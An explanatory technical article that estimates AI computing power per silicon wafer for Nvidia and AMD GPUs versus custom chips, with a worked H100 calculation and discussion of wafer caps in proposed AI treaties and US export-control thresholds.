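# Compute per Wafer: Custom AI Chips Compared with General-Purpose GPUs

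## Wafers, AI chips and the idea of a wafer cap

Compute per wafer is the amount of AI computing power that a chip design yields from one silicon wafer. Factories print many copies of the same chip on each wafer, a thin disc typically 300 mm across. Two designs made on the same production line can yield different amounts of computing power per wafer, because one uses more of its area for arithmetic or loses fewer chips to defects.

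Compute per wafer matters to chip buyers because advanced wafers are expensive. It would also matter to governments if they ever limited the number of wafers used for AI chips, since it would determine how much computing power the limit allowed. Custom chips, which are built almost entirely for neural networks, should in principle provide more compute per wafer than the more general processors from Nvidia and AMD. Checking whether they do requires comparing die sizes and published ratings, which in turn requires knowing some technical terms.

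### From wafer to package

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the manufacturing steps in *How AI Chips Are Made*. Designers spend a year or longer laying out a cutting-edge AI chip for one particular manufacturing process. The factory, or fab, turns the layout into photomasks, which work like stencils. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a mask and etches the resulting pattern into the material underneath. Hundreds of steps build up the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. The wafer stays whole during these steps, so trillions of transistors form together. A second plant then usually saws the wafer into dies, rectangles that each hold one copy of the design, and tests them. Yield is the share of dies that work well enough to use. A maker can often rescue a flawed die by switching off the damaged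 part.

A lithography machine projects the mask onto the wafer one small field at a time. The largest field on the usual machines measures 26 mm by 33 mm, or 858 square mm. Engineers call this the reticle limit (a reticle is a photomask), and an ordinary die cannot exceed it. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square mm, equal to about 82 of these fields, but fewer fit because rectangles cannot fill a circle completely.

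TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, sells processes called N5 and N3, known in the industry as "five nanometres" and "three nanometres". These numbers now label generations of process, though decades ago they measured a part of the transistor. Each generation has variants, such as N4 in the N5 family. A newer process packs more transistors into the same area, so an N3 chip will tend to provide more compute per wafer than an N5 chip even if its design is no better. A fair comparison of two designs therefore needs chips from the same process family.

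The good dies then go into packages. An AI chip must fetch data very quickly, so the maker places stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the compute die. TSMC joins them using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor introduced in 2022, has one compute die and six memory stacks, five of which are enabled in the common versions, according to IAPS. Customers buy the whole package as "a chip", and a package may hold more than one compute die. Nvidia's later Blackwell products join two large dies and use about twice the silicon of the H100, so per-chip comparisons between them are rather misleading. Comparing compute per wafer avoids that problem. This measure leaves out the separate wafers used for HBM, which memory makers produce on their own lines.

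### Matrix units

A neural network stores what it has learned as large tables of numbers called weights. If one layer represents each word of a text as a list of 10,000 numbers and multiplies that list by a 10,000-by-10,000 table of weights, each number in the result takes 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions. The network then applies a simple function to each result, such as replacing negative values with zero, which takes a few operations. Matrix multiplication therefore accounts for more than 99.9% of this layer's arithmetic (calculated).

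Training keeps the same proportions but adds more multiplication. After the forward pass, the computer works backwards to find how the error depends on the layer's inputs and on its weights. Each of these calculations is another matrix multiplication of the same size. The standard estimate is therefore that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each word or word fragment, with two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

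A matrix unit is a block of circuitry built only to multiply matrices. Google's version is a square grid of small circuits, each holding one weight. Input numbers move across the grid, and each circuit multiplies its input by its weight and adds the result to a running total that moves down the column. A grid of 128 by 128 performs 16,384 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Counting each step as two operations, that makes about 33 trillion FLOP per second, or 33 TFLOP/s, at one billion cycles a second (calculated). An ordinary processor core has to fetch an instruction and its operands for every few operations, and the fetching takes more area and energy than the arithmetic. The grid reduces this fetching by using each input number in 128 multiplications.

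Bigger grids reuse data more but are harder to fill. A 128 by 128 table of weights fills only a quarter of a 256 by 256 grid, and the rest of the grid does nothing useful.

### GPUs and custom AI chips

A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many programmable cores, each with its own small matrix units. The H100 has 132 active cores with four matrix units each, and each unit completes 512 multiply-and-add steps per cycle in 16-bit arithmetic. The cores can run almost any parallel program. They keep thousands of threads in progress, and circuits on the chip select which threads run at any moment, so a core can work on other threads while one waits for memory.

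Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the best-known custom AI chip. The fourth generation has two cores with four matrix units each. Each unit is a 128-by-128 grid that performs 32 times as many steps per cycle as an H100 unit. A compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, works out beforehand when data will move and when each unit will run. The chip therefore needs much less scheduling circuitry than a GPU, and its designer can use the area for arithmetic or on-chip memory. This approach works because a neural network's sequence of operations is largely known before it starts, so it is less suited to irregular programs.

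This case for expecting more compute per wafer from custom chips is weaker than it looks, because the two kinds of design have been converging. GPUs got their name from drawing images, but IAPS points out that some are now primarily AI processors, with dedicated features for the same tensor (matrix-like) operations as TPUs. According to IAPS, the remaining difference is that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also have features for unrelated work such as genomics and graph analysis. Those features take up some chip area, but not necessarily a large share. Custom chips also need programmable circuits for the steps between multiplications. The label "custom" also reflects a business difference, since a custom chip usually comes from, or is made to order for, one cloud or AI company, while Nvidia and AMD sell to everyone.

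### Number formats and sparse ratings

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. BF16 uses 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven for the fraction, which sets the precision. The usual FP8 format for weights has four exponent bits and three fraction bits. FP4 has two exponent bits and one fraction bit, which leaves 15 distinct values. The number 2.7 becomes about 2.703 in BF16, 2.75 in FP8 and 3 in FP4. Software can limit the rounding error by giving each block of numbers a shared scaling factor, and developers now train some large models partly in FP8.

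Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers and less data movement, so chipmakers generally aim to double the speed each time they halve the length. They also quote "sparse" ratings. On Nvidia's chips, these apply when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The hardware can skip the zeros, which doubles the rating again. Developers seldom force weights into that pattern during training, so the dense rating is the relevant one.

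The H100's advertised peak throughput varies by a factor of four depending on the number format and whether sparsity is included. Its disclosed dense peak is about 990 TFLOP/s in BF16 and about 1,980 in FP8, and the FP8 figure rises to about 3,960 with sparsity. Comparing one maker's sparse FP8 figure with another's dense BF16 figure is therefore worthless, but easy to do by accident.

The choice of number format also affects policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require monitoring of any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would reach that threshold in 7.3 days, assuming FP8 and half of peak speed. In BF16, the same chips would need 14.6 days (calculated).

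### What a wafer cap would limit

A wafer cap limits the number of wafers that may go into AI chips in a given period. The new computing power it permits is the number of wafers multiplied by compute per wafer. Under a hypothetical cap of 100,000 wafers a year, a design that provides 50 PFLOP/s per wafer (one PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s) would add up to 5 million PFLOP/s a year. A cap would give designers a stronger reason to increase compute per wafer. If they raised it to 75 PFLOP/s, the annual total could rise to 7.5 million PFLOP/s while still complying with the cap.

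Growth of this sort could limit how long an agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause on frontier AI between rival countries. Cooperation holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the deal. But if compute keeps growing during the pause, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner, and the other side has less time to respond. In one worked example, the agreement can be supported only through month 18.9. A wafer cap would slow the compute growth that comes from making more chips, but not the growth that comes from making better ones, and it would not affect chips already in data centres.

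Wafers are a useful unit for a cap mostly because they are hard to redefine. A limit on the number of chips encourages companies to build bigger packages, and a limit in FLOP/s requires agreement on the number format. Wafers are physical objects of standard size that pass through few plants. The difficulty is deciding which wafers to count, since the same advanced processes also make phone processors. The notes to a treaty draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest recognising AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their matrix-multiply circuits. But HBM is attached to the die only at packaging, so an inspector looking at bare wafers would have to rely on the circuits or the design files.

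### Proposals to limit or monitor chip production

The two treaty drafts that cover chip production in most detail do not count wafers. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a cap. Its Article VI would require monitoring of AI chips from fabrication, including HBM production, packaging and testing, until they reach declared data centres. Plants that inspectors cannot track would have to stop making AI chips. The article's last paragraph would let the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit the number of AI chips produced each year. It sets no figure, but the limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, while preventing a stockpile that would help a country race ahead after quitting the treaty.

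The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries a closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its Article VI includes the monitoring and the halt for untracked plants but sets no annual limit. The draft also defines an "H100-equivalent" as 990 TFLOP/s in FP16 (another 16-bit format), or a score of 15,840 on a scale that multiplies dense speed by the bit length of the numbers. Because speed usually doubles when bit length halves, a chip tends to get the same score in FP8 as in FP16. The draft applies this unit to clusters of chips. A production cap measured in the same unit would close the gap left by a wafer cap, because a better design would use up more of the allowance.

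The other provision, Article VIII, puts the design of higher-performing or more efficient AI chips, along with advances in fabricating them, on a list of research that the treaty's agency would either control or ban. If these restrictions held, compute per wafer could rise only as far as the best existing designs and processes allowed, and a wafer cap would come much closer to being a compute cap.

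Both drafts rely on a few companies dominating the chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced AI logic chips at around 90% and note that the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, though they acknowledge an emerging Chinese supply chain. If monitoring proved infeasible, they would ban all new AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) adopts the same basic regime, tracking production so that only monitored data centres receive new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that secret fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, but that they become more feasible as an agreement tries to control smaller amounts of compute.

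Work on verification comes closer to counting wafers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a duty to declare AI chips and the machines that make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes fab inspections to check that a plant has the capacity it claims. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could bound a plant's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. The number of machines is almost a wafer count, because manufacturers rate lithography machines in wafers per hour.

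Looser proposals use other units or none. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* calls for a US-China limit on gigawatts of additional data centres. *We need a hardware moratorium now* would halt new accelerators for training clusters. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists silicon wafers among the supply chain's choke points, but it is referring to the firms that supply blank wafers, which are used in every sort of chip. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Chip factories would register and accept inspections under that plan, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The plan includes cap-and-trade only as an option for consumer chips, if their production heads towards twice current levels.

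None of this is close to adoption. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, and that the executive who had proposed pacing AI development conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable.

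## How to estimate compute per wafer

A chip's compute per wafer is the peak speed of one finished package multiplied by the number of working packages that a wafer supplies. When every package holds the same number of identical compute dies, the formula is:

compute per wafer = dense peak per package × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per package

Chipmakers publish peak speed, but only some publish die area and hardly any publish yields, so estimating the later terms takes most of the work. Nvidia's H100 is a convenient example because Nvidia has disclosed its die area and the number of cores it switches off, which leaves yield as the main unknown.

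The same chain also runs backwards, from chips to wafers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a dataset in which the research group estimates how much of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity each big AI chip designer uses. To convert chip sales into wafers, Epoch AI uses this formula:

wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Epoch AI's "dies per wafer" is already adjusted for packages with more than one compute die. Using the unadjusted number of dies per wafer in its formula for a two-die package would give half the true number of wafers.

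### Number format and peak speed

A comparison should use the same number format for every chip. BF16 is the safest choice for training because nearly all recent training chips support it. An FP8 figure is also worth giving, though older chips may not support FP8. The A100, which preceded the H100, has a dense BF16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s. It also performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but only on integers. Epoch AI's separate hardware database has a column for each chip's best speed in any format of 8 bits or wider, and it lists the integer figure there for the A100. That is fine for a broad survey but would mislead someone comparing training chips, since developers don't normally train large models in 8-bit integers.

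Mistaking a sparse rating for a dense one causes a bigger error, because it doubles the estimate. On its H100 product page, Nvidia lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, with an asterisk beside each format's name. The architecture paper Nvidia issued when it announced the chip lists about 1,000 dense and 2,000 sparse for BF16, so the product page must be using sparse ratings. Halving them gives dense peaks of 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8.

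A quick calculation can catch this kind of error:

peak = 2 × number of multipliers × clock speed

The factor of 2 is there because each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. The SXM version of the H100, which plugs into server boards, has 132 cores, each with 4 matrix units that perform 512 steps per cycle in BF16. That gives 270,336 steps, or 540,672 operations, per cycle. A peak of 989 TFLOP/s implies a clock of 1.83 GHz (calculated), which is plausible. The sparse rating would imply 3.66 GHz, which is far too fast for a chip of this kind.

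The estimate should use the maximum clock speed for matrix work, which can be lower than the card's overall maximum. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, runs the same check on the PCIe version, a slower card with 114 active cores. Its rating of 756 TFLOP/s implies 1,620 MHz, which Nvidia's paper gives as the maximum for matrix work. The card's specification sheet lists a higher maximum of 1,755 MHz. Using it would give 819 TFLOP/s, about 8% too much (calculated). Launch documents can also give figures that are too high. An early version of the architecture paper put the PCIe card at 800 TFLOP/s and marked the clock as not final.

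### Which dies to count

A package contains several kinds of silicon, and the count excludes the HBM stacks and the interposer. The interposer is the slab of silicon beneath the dies in a CoWoS package, and in the H100 it carries wiring and does no computing.

Compute per wafer is harder to estimate for packages that split the processor across several dies. Some designers put the memory controllers and external links on separate input/output (I/O) dies, or stack the compute dies on base dies, and make the I/O or base dies on an older, cheaper process. For example, a hypothetical package might deliver 2,000 TFLOP/s from 800 square mm of N5 compute dies, which sit on 1,400 square mm of I/O dies made on an older process. That is 2.5 TFLOP/s per square mm of compute die, but only 0.9 TFLOP/s per square mm when the I/O dies are included. Counting only the compute dies makes the estimate 2.75 times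 as high, a larger gap than most real differences between designs.

The H100's memory controllers, links and cache share one die with its cores, so they all take up leading-edge silicon. Counting only compute dies therefore favors a design that puts I/O on separate dies, because the count excludes that design's I/O circuits but includes the H100's.

Whether that advantage is real depends on which wafers are scarce. If a cap covers only N5 and N3 wafers, moving the I/O circuits to an older process frees leading-edge area for arithmetic, and counting only compute dies is correct. If the cap covers the older process too, the I/O dies also count, and compute per wafer is the package's speed divided by the sum of the leading-edge and older-process wafers it needs. Epoch AI counts only wafers from TSMC's N5 and N3 families. A careful comparison gives both results, because a single figure doesn't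 show which wafers were counted.

### Die area, disclosed or estimated

Nvidia gives the H100's die area as 814 square mm and its process as TSMC 4N, a version of N5 customised for Nvidia. Many designers publish neither the die area nor the process. Epoch AI tracks more than 180 AI accelerators in its hardware database, mostly from their datasheets, and often leaves columns empty because the data is missing.

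When the die area is undisclosed, a photograph of the bare package is usually the best evidence. HBM stacks come in standard sizes, so they can provide the scale. Epoch AI assumes a footprint of 11 by 11 mm for each stack when it estimates the size of interposers. On that assumption, a compute die that is 2.3 stacks wide and 2.6 stacks long in a photograph measures about 25.3 by 28.6 mm, or 724 square mm. An error of 3% in both lengths becomes an error of about 6% in area, so the estimate should be a range of 680 to 770 square mm. Perspective, blurred edges and the filler around the dies can easily add more error, and two adjacent dies can look like one.

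The reticle limit and a disclosed transistor count can help narrow the range. If an estimate exceeds the reticle limit of 858 square mm, the object in the picture is more than one die or isn't a die. Dividing the transistor count by the most transistors the process can fit into one square mm gives the die's minimum area. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US export rule, lets factories estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying its area by this maximum density. It warns that the result may be well above the true count. Real dies are larger than the minimum because cache, links and wiring don't pack as tightly. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 98 million per square mm (calculated).

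Analysts' figures are useful but seldom independent of one another. A dozen websites can repeat one measurement from one photograph without adding any evidence. Epoch AI takes its die sizes from public specifications, analyst reports and news coverage, so its number may have the same origin as the analyst's figure it seems to confirm. But Epoch AI gives low, median and high values for each parameter, and any estimate of an undisclosed die area needs at least a range like this.

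### Dies per wafer

Dividing the area of the wafer by the area of the die gives 87 H100 dies, which is far too many because it ignores the space lost at the rim. The standard correction subtracts an estimate of the dies lost there:

dies per wafer = π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here A is the die area and d is the usable diameter. The first term divides the wafer's usable area by the die area. The second divides the circumference by the diagonal of a square die, which roughly gives the number of dies that the edge cuts through. Factories also cannot use the outermost ring of the wafer, so Epoch AI excludes 3 mm at the edge, which reduces the usable diameter from 300 to 294 mm.

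For the H100, the first term is 67,887 ÷ 814, or 83.4, and the second is 923.6 ÷ 40.3, or 22.9. Subtracting the second from the first gives 60.5, which rounds down to 60 candidate dies (calculated). The simple division overstates the number by more than 40%. The error is smaller for smaller dies, so skipping the correction would bias a comparison towards designs with large dies.

The formula slightly undercounts dies this large. An 814 square mm die fits the lithography machine's 26 by 33 mm field only if its sides are about 25 to 26 mm and 31 to 33 mm. With 0.1 mm between dies for the saw, 64 to 67 of them fit into a 294 mm circle, depending on the exact sides (calculated). Drawing the grid is better when both sides are known, but they usually aren't. The formula needs only the area, so its result of 60 is more comparable with figures for other chips.

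### Die yield and partly disabled dies

Dust and process faults leave small defects scattered across the wafer. If they fall at random, the share of dies with no defect at all is:

defect-free share = e^(−A × D)

D is the defect density, normally in defects per square cm, so the area must also be in square cm. A density of 0.1 is a reasonable assumption for a mature advanced process, though TSMC's current figure for 4N is not public. An H100 die of 8.14 square cm would then have 0.81 defects on average, and 44% of dies would have none (calculated).

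The H100's true yield is surely higher, because Nvidia can sell dies with faulty parts switched off. According to Nvidia, the full die has 144 cores, arranged in 72 pairs. The SXM version uses 66 of those pairs, so up to six pairs can be faulty. It also uses 50 of the die's 60 MB of shared cache and 10 of its 12 memory controllers.

How much this helps depends on where the defects are. Suppose cores occupy 60% of the die (assumed). At 0.1 defects per square cm, the cores on an average die contain 0.49 defects, and only around one die in a million has more than six, so core defects ruin almost no dies. The other 40% of the die contains 0.33 defects on average, and about 72% of dies have none there (calculated). The spare cache and memory controllers would raise the share of usable dies somewhat, while dies that run too slowly or draw too much power would lower it.

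Epoch AI estimates that yields on advanced processes range from 50% to 85% and fall as dies get larger. For the H100, 70% is a sensible central estimate because it is near the middle of that range and close to the defect model's result, although both the range and the model's result are estimates rather than measurements.

An estimate can easily count the same defects twice. The H100's 989 TFLOP/s rating already excludes 12 disabled cores, so combining it with the 44% yield of perfect dies understates compute per wafer by more than a third. Using all 144 cores with the 70% yield has the opposite effect, overstating it by 9%. If Nvidia sold only perfect dies with all 144 cores running, each wafer would provide roughly 30% less compute than it does with the disabled cores (calculated, with the same assumed defect density). On a die this large, spare cores therefore increase compute per wafer,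 even though they take up area that goes unused in the finished product.

Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a cloud vendor's guide, reports that Nvidia can use dies with fewer than the 132 working cores needed for the SXM version in the PCIe version. The architecture paper is consistent with this, since it says the PCIe card can have seven or eight of the die's eight core clusters. Strictly, compute per wafer includes every product made from the wafer. If 42 of the 60 candidate dies went into SXM cards and six into PCIe cards, the six would add about 11% to the wafer's total (calculated). Nvidia does not publish the split, so the H100 estimate leaves out the PCIe cards and is slightly low.

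### Packaging loss and the H100 result

Good dies can still be lost in packaging, because if CoWoS assembly fails, the maker discards the die and the memory attached to it. Epoch AI estimates a success rate of 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S, the mature version used for the H100's generation. It assumes lower rates for CoWoS-L, the newer version that joins the two dies of a Blackwell package. A CoWoS-L failure is also more expensive because it can waste two large dies.

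With a packaging yield of 97%, one wafer supplies 40.7 working H100s, which together provide about 40 PFLOP/s in BF16:

| Step | H100 SXM value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dense peak, BF16 | 989 TFLOP/s | Disclosed (half the sparse rating) |
| Silicon counted | One compute die, TSMC 4N | Disclosed |
| Die area | 814 square mm | Disclosed |
| Candidate dies per wafer | 60 | Calculated |
| Die yield | 70% (50% to 85%) | Estimated |
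| Packaging yield | 97% (95% to 99%) | Estimated |
| Working packages per wafer | 40.7 | Calculated |
| Compute per wafer, BF16 | 40 PFLOP/s | Calculated |
| Compute per wafer, FP8 | 81 PFLOP/s | Calculated |

By Epoch AI's formula, 100,000 H100s would therefore take about 2,450 wafers.

### Which uncertainty matters most

For the H100, yield matters far more than anything else. Changing one input at a time gives these results (all calculated):

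| Changed input | PFLOP/s per wafer, BF16 | Difference from 40.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Die yield 50% | 28.8 | −29% |
| Die yield 85% | 48.9 | +21% |
| Die area 10% smaller (733 square mm) | 45.7 | +13% |
| Die area at the reticle limit (858 square mm) | 37.6 | −7% |
| 67 candidate dies, from a drawn grid | 45.0 | +12% |
| Packaging yield 95% | 39.5 | −2% |
| Packaging yield 99% | 41.1 | +2% |

The two area rows show how the estimate would change if Nvidia had kept the die size secret and an analyst had estimated it fairly well. Nvidia disclosed the die size, so those rows don't add to the H100's real uncertainty. Setting all the remaining inputs to their unfavourable values gives 28 PFLOP/s, and setting them all to their favourable values gives 56, but they are unlikely to all err in the same direction. Epoch AI accounts for this with Monte Carlo sampling, drawing a random value for each parameter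 thousands of times and looking at the spread of the results. A simpler approximation, which treats the errors as independent, gives about 29 to 50 PFLOP/s for the H100.

Outside evidence does little to narrow the estimate of compute-die yield. Epoch AI finds that its results agree closely with other analysts'. For example, it estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's 192,000. But that comparison tests estimates of chip sales and interposer sizes, and depends very little on the yield of compute dies.

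Another of Epoch AI's checks comes closer to testing yield. In 2025 Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, slower versions of the H100 made for China. Epoch AI divided that sum by its estimate of the cost of one H20's parts and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, in line with outside reports. That implies the parts cost roughly $2,900 per chip. At Epoch AI's median price of $17,500 for an N5 wafer, and assuming an H100-sized die, the compute die accounts for only about $430 of this. Cutting the yield from 70% to 50% would add about $170, or 6% of the total (calculated). The reported number of chips is too imprecise to show a difference that small.

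When a chip's die area is undisclosed, uncertainty about area can affect the estimate as much as uncertainty about yield. If the die is known only to be between 500 and 800 square mm, a wafer could hold from 106 down to 61 candidate dies. That is a factor of 1.7, equal to the effect of Epoch AI's whole yield range. Larger dies are also more likely to contain defects. If 40% of each die is vulnerable to them, as assumed for the H100, the gap in working dies per wafer grows to nearly a factor of two (calculated).

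Area matters even more in a comparison of two chips, because chips from the same process have much the same defect density, so an error in the density largely cancels. Suppose the density is really 0.2 defects per square cm and not 0.1. Under the defect model, compute per wafer would be 28% lower for the H100 and 24% lower for a 700 square mm rival from the same process with the same share of vulnerable area. The ratio between them would change by only about 5%. An error in the rival's die area would not cancel. A comparison can be more reliable than either of the figures in it, provided that both chips come from the same process and have similar amounts of spare circuitry.

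### Compute per area in US export law

US export controls already contain a measure of compute per unit of silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, uses two formulas to decide which AI chips need a licence:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = total processing performance ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The bit length is the number of bits in the longest input to the multiplication. Total processing performance (TPP) is the datasheet's dense peak in TFLOP/s multiplied by the bit length. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds up the scores of all the processing units in the chip, ignores sparse ratings, and uses the format with the highest score. The H100 scores about 15,830 in either BF16 or FP8 (calculated). The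 treaty draft's score of 15,840 for an "H100-equivalent" uses the same measure, with the peak rounded slightly more. Because the highest score counts, a chip with an unusually fast 4-bit mode can have a high TPP without being any faster in BF16.

Dividing the H100's score by 814 square mm gives a performance density of 19.4. The A100 gets a TPP of 4,992 and a density of 6.0 (both calculated), which puts it just above the main thresholds. The bureau introduced the present two-tier structure in October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced an earlier list of criteria. In the text as amended in 2025, the tiers are:

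| TPP | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper (3A090.a) |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Upper (3A090.a) |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Lower (3A090.b) |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Lower (3A090.b) |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. A newer rule, in force since 19 November 2026, changes other parts of the system but not the chip thresholds. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) lists the rule's main changes: new controls on remote access, more countries that need licences, stricter checks by chip factories, and the repeal of most of a worldwide licensing plan from January 2025.

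The density test stops makers from avoiding the TPP threshold of 4,800 by splitting a chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, but it would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would stay in the upper tier. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs more than 811 square mm of silicon to leave the upper tier, and about 3,000 to leave both tiers (calculated). The rule encourages designs that spread their arithmetic over more silicon, whereas a wafer cap would encourage designs that fit more arithmetic into less silicon.

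Applicable die area includes the full area of every logic die made on a process that uses non-planar transistors. In these transistors, the current-carrying channel rises above the silicon surface, usually as a thin fin. Leading processes have used them since about the 16 nm generation. The area includes disabled cores and I/O dies made on older non-planar processes, but excludes memory dies and interposers that contain only wiring. The hypothetical split package described earlier would have a TPP of 32,000. Its density would be 40 if calculated from the 800 square mm of compute dies alone, but 14.5 under the legal definition if the I/O dies also use non-planar transistors.

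Performance density is thus close to compute per wafer, but it doesn't account for manufacturing. A wafer's 40.7 working H100s contain about 33,200 square mm of silicon, or 47% of the wafer, so multiplying performance density by 33,200 gives TPP per wafer for a die of this size and yield. On that basis, the 5.92 threshold corresponds to about 12 PFLOP/s per wafer in BF16, less than a third of what the H100 achieves. Smaller dies waste less of the wafer, so at equal performance density and under the same defect assumptions, a design with 400 square mm dies would provide roughly 30% more compute per wafer than one with 800 square mm dies (calculated). The legal measure also treats a square mm from a 16 nm process the same as one from N3, although an N3 wafer is far more expensive and holds many more transistors per square mm.

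Per-chip thresholds also don't limit the number of chips. In a 2025 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned the commerce secretary of "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". He proposed keeping TPP and performance density among the tests for each chip, while also capping China's total AI computing power at 10% of America's.

The newest US rules have begun to regulate total computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as a way to stop companies from evading the chip controls by renting computers abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China, Macau or other countries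 under a US arms embargo. That is the combined performance of about 760 H100s, or the output of 19 wafers (calculated).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider exports to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as Nvidia's H200. It sets no limit on performance density, but the exporter must certify that making the chips will not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American customers. Epoch AI cites this condition as one reason it built its component dataset, since checking it requires converting chip counts into quantities of wafers, packaging and memory.

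## Nvidia and AMD GPUs

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a dense BF16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s. Rubin, the company's newest data-centre GPU, has a peak of 4,000 TFLOP/s, almost 13 times as much. Compute per wafer rose only about sixfold from the A100 to Rubin (calculated), mainly because a Rubin package contains about twice as much compute silicon. The sixfold gain includes the effect of two moves to newer processes, from N7 to the N5 family and then to N3.

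The table applies the H100 method to five Nvidia GPUs and four AMD GPUs, with the MI455X representing AMD's MI400 series. The makers disclosed the peak figures, which are in dense TFLOP/s per package. The last two columns are calculated for BF16. For AMD's stacked chips, the first per-wafer figure counts only the wafers used for the compute dies, and the second also counts the wafers used for the dies underneath.

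| GPU | Compute process | Compute-die area (square mm) | Other logic dies | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | TFLOP/s per square mm | PFLOP/s per wafer (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | N7 | 826, disclosed | None | 312 | – | – | 0.38 | 12 (9–16) |
| Nvidia H100 | 4N | 814, disclosed | None | 989 | 1,979 | – | 1.2 | 40 (29–50) |
| Nvidia B200 | 4NP | 2 × 814, estimated | None | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 | 48 (34–60) |
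| Nvidia B300 | 4NP | 2 × 814, estimated | None | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1.5 | 48 (34–60) |
| Nvidia Rubin | N3P | 2 × 814, estimated | I/O dies | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 2.5 | 77 (54–97) |
| AMD MI250X | N6 | 2 × 724, estimated | None | 383 | – | – | 0.26 | 9 (6–11) |
| AMD MI300X | N5 | 8 × 110, disclosed | 4 base dies, N6 | 1,307 | 2,615 | – | 1.5 | 75 (65–81); with base dies 25 (20–37) |
| AMD MI355X | N3P | 8 × 110, disclosed | 2 base dies, N6 | 2,517 | 5,033 | 10,066 | 2.9 | 144 (125–156); with base dies 39 (29–64) |
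| AMD MI455X | N2 | 8 × 160, estimated | 2 base dies and 2 I/O dies, N3P | 5,030 | 20,130 | 40,260 | 3.9 | 183 (125–275); with base dies 63 (45–80) |

The area figures vary in precision and sourcing. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, by Nvidia engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024), gives exact areas for the A100 and H100 but only "more than 1,600" square mm for the two dies of Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. AMD disclosed the 110 square mm figure at a chip-design conference in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026). The MI250X area is a figure that analysts commonly use.

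The assumed yield for large dies is the H100's, 70% (range 50% to 85%). For AMD's 110 square mm compute dies it is 90% (80% to 95%). At the defect density assumed for the H100, these dies would average 0.11 defects each, and AMD builds 36 cores into each MI355X compute die but needs only 32, so defects alone would rule out about 4% of them. The assumed yield is lower than that implies because some dies will run too slowly. The MI455X's yield is set at 85% because N2 is so new. Packages with one compute die keep the H100's packaging yield of 97%, while the others have an assumed yield of 92% (85% to 97%) because they need more connections between dies.

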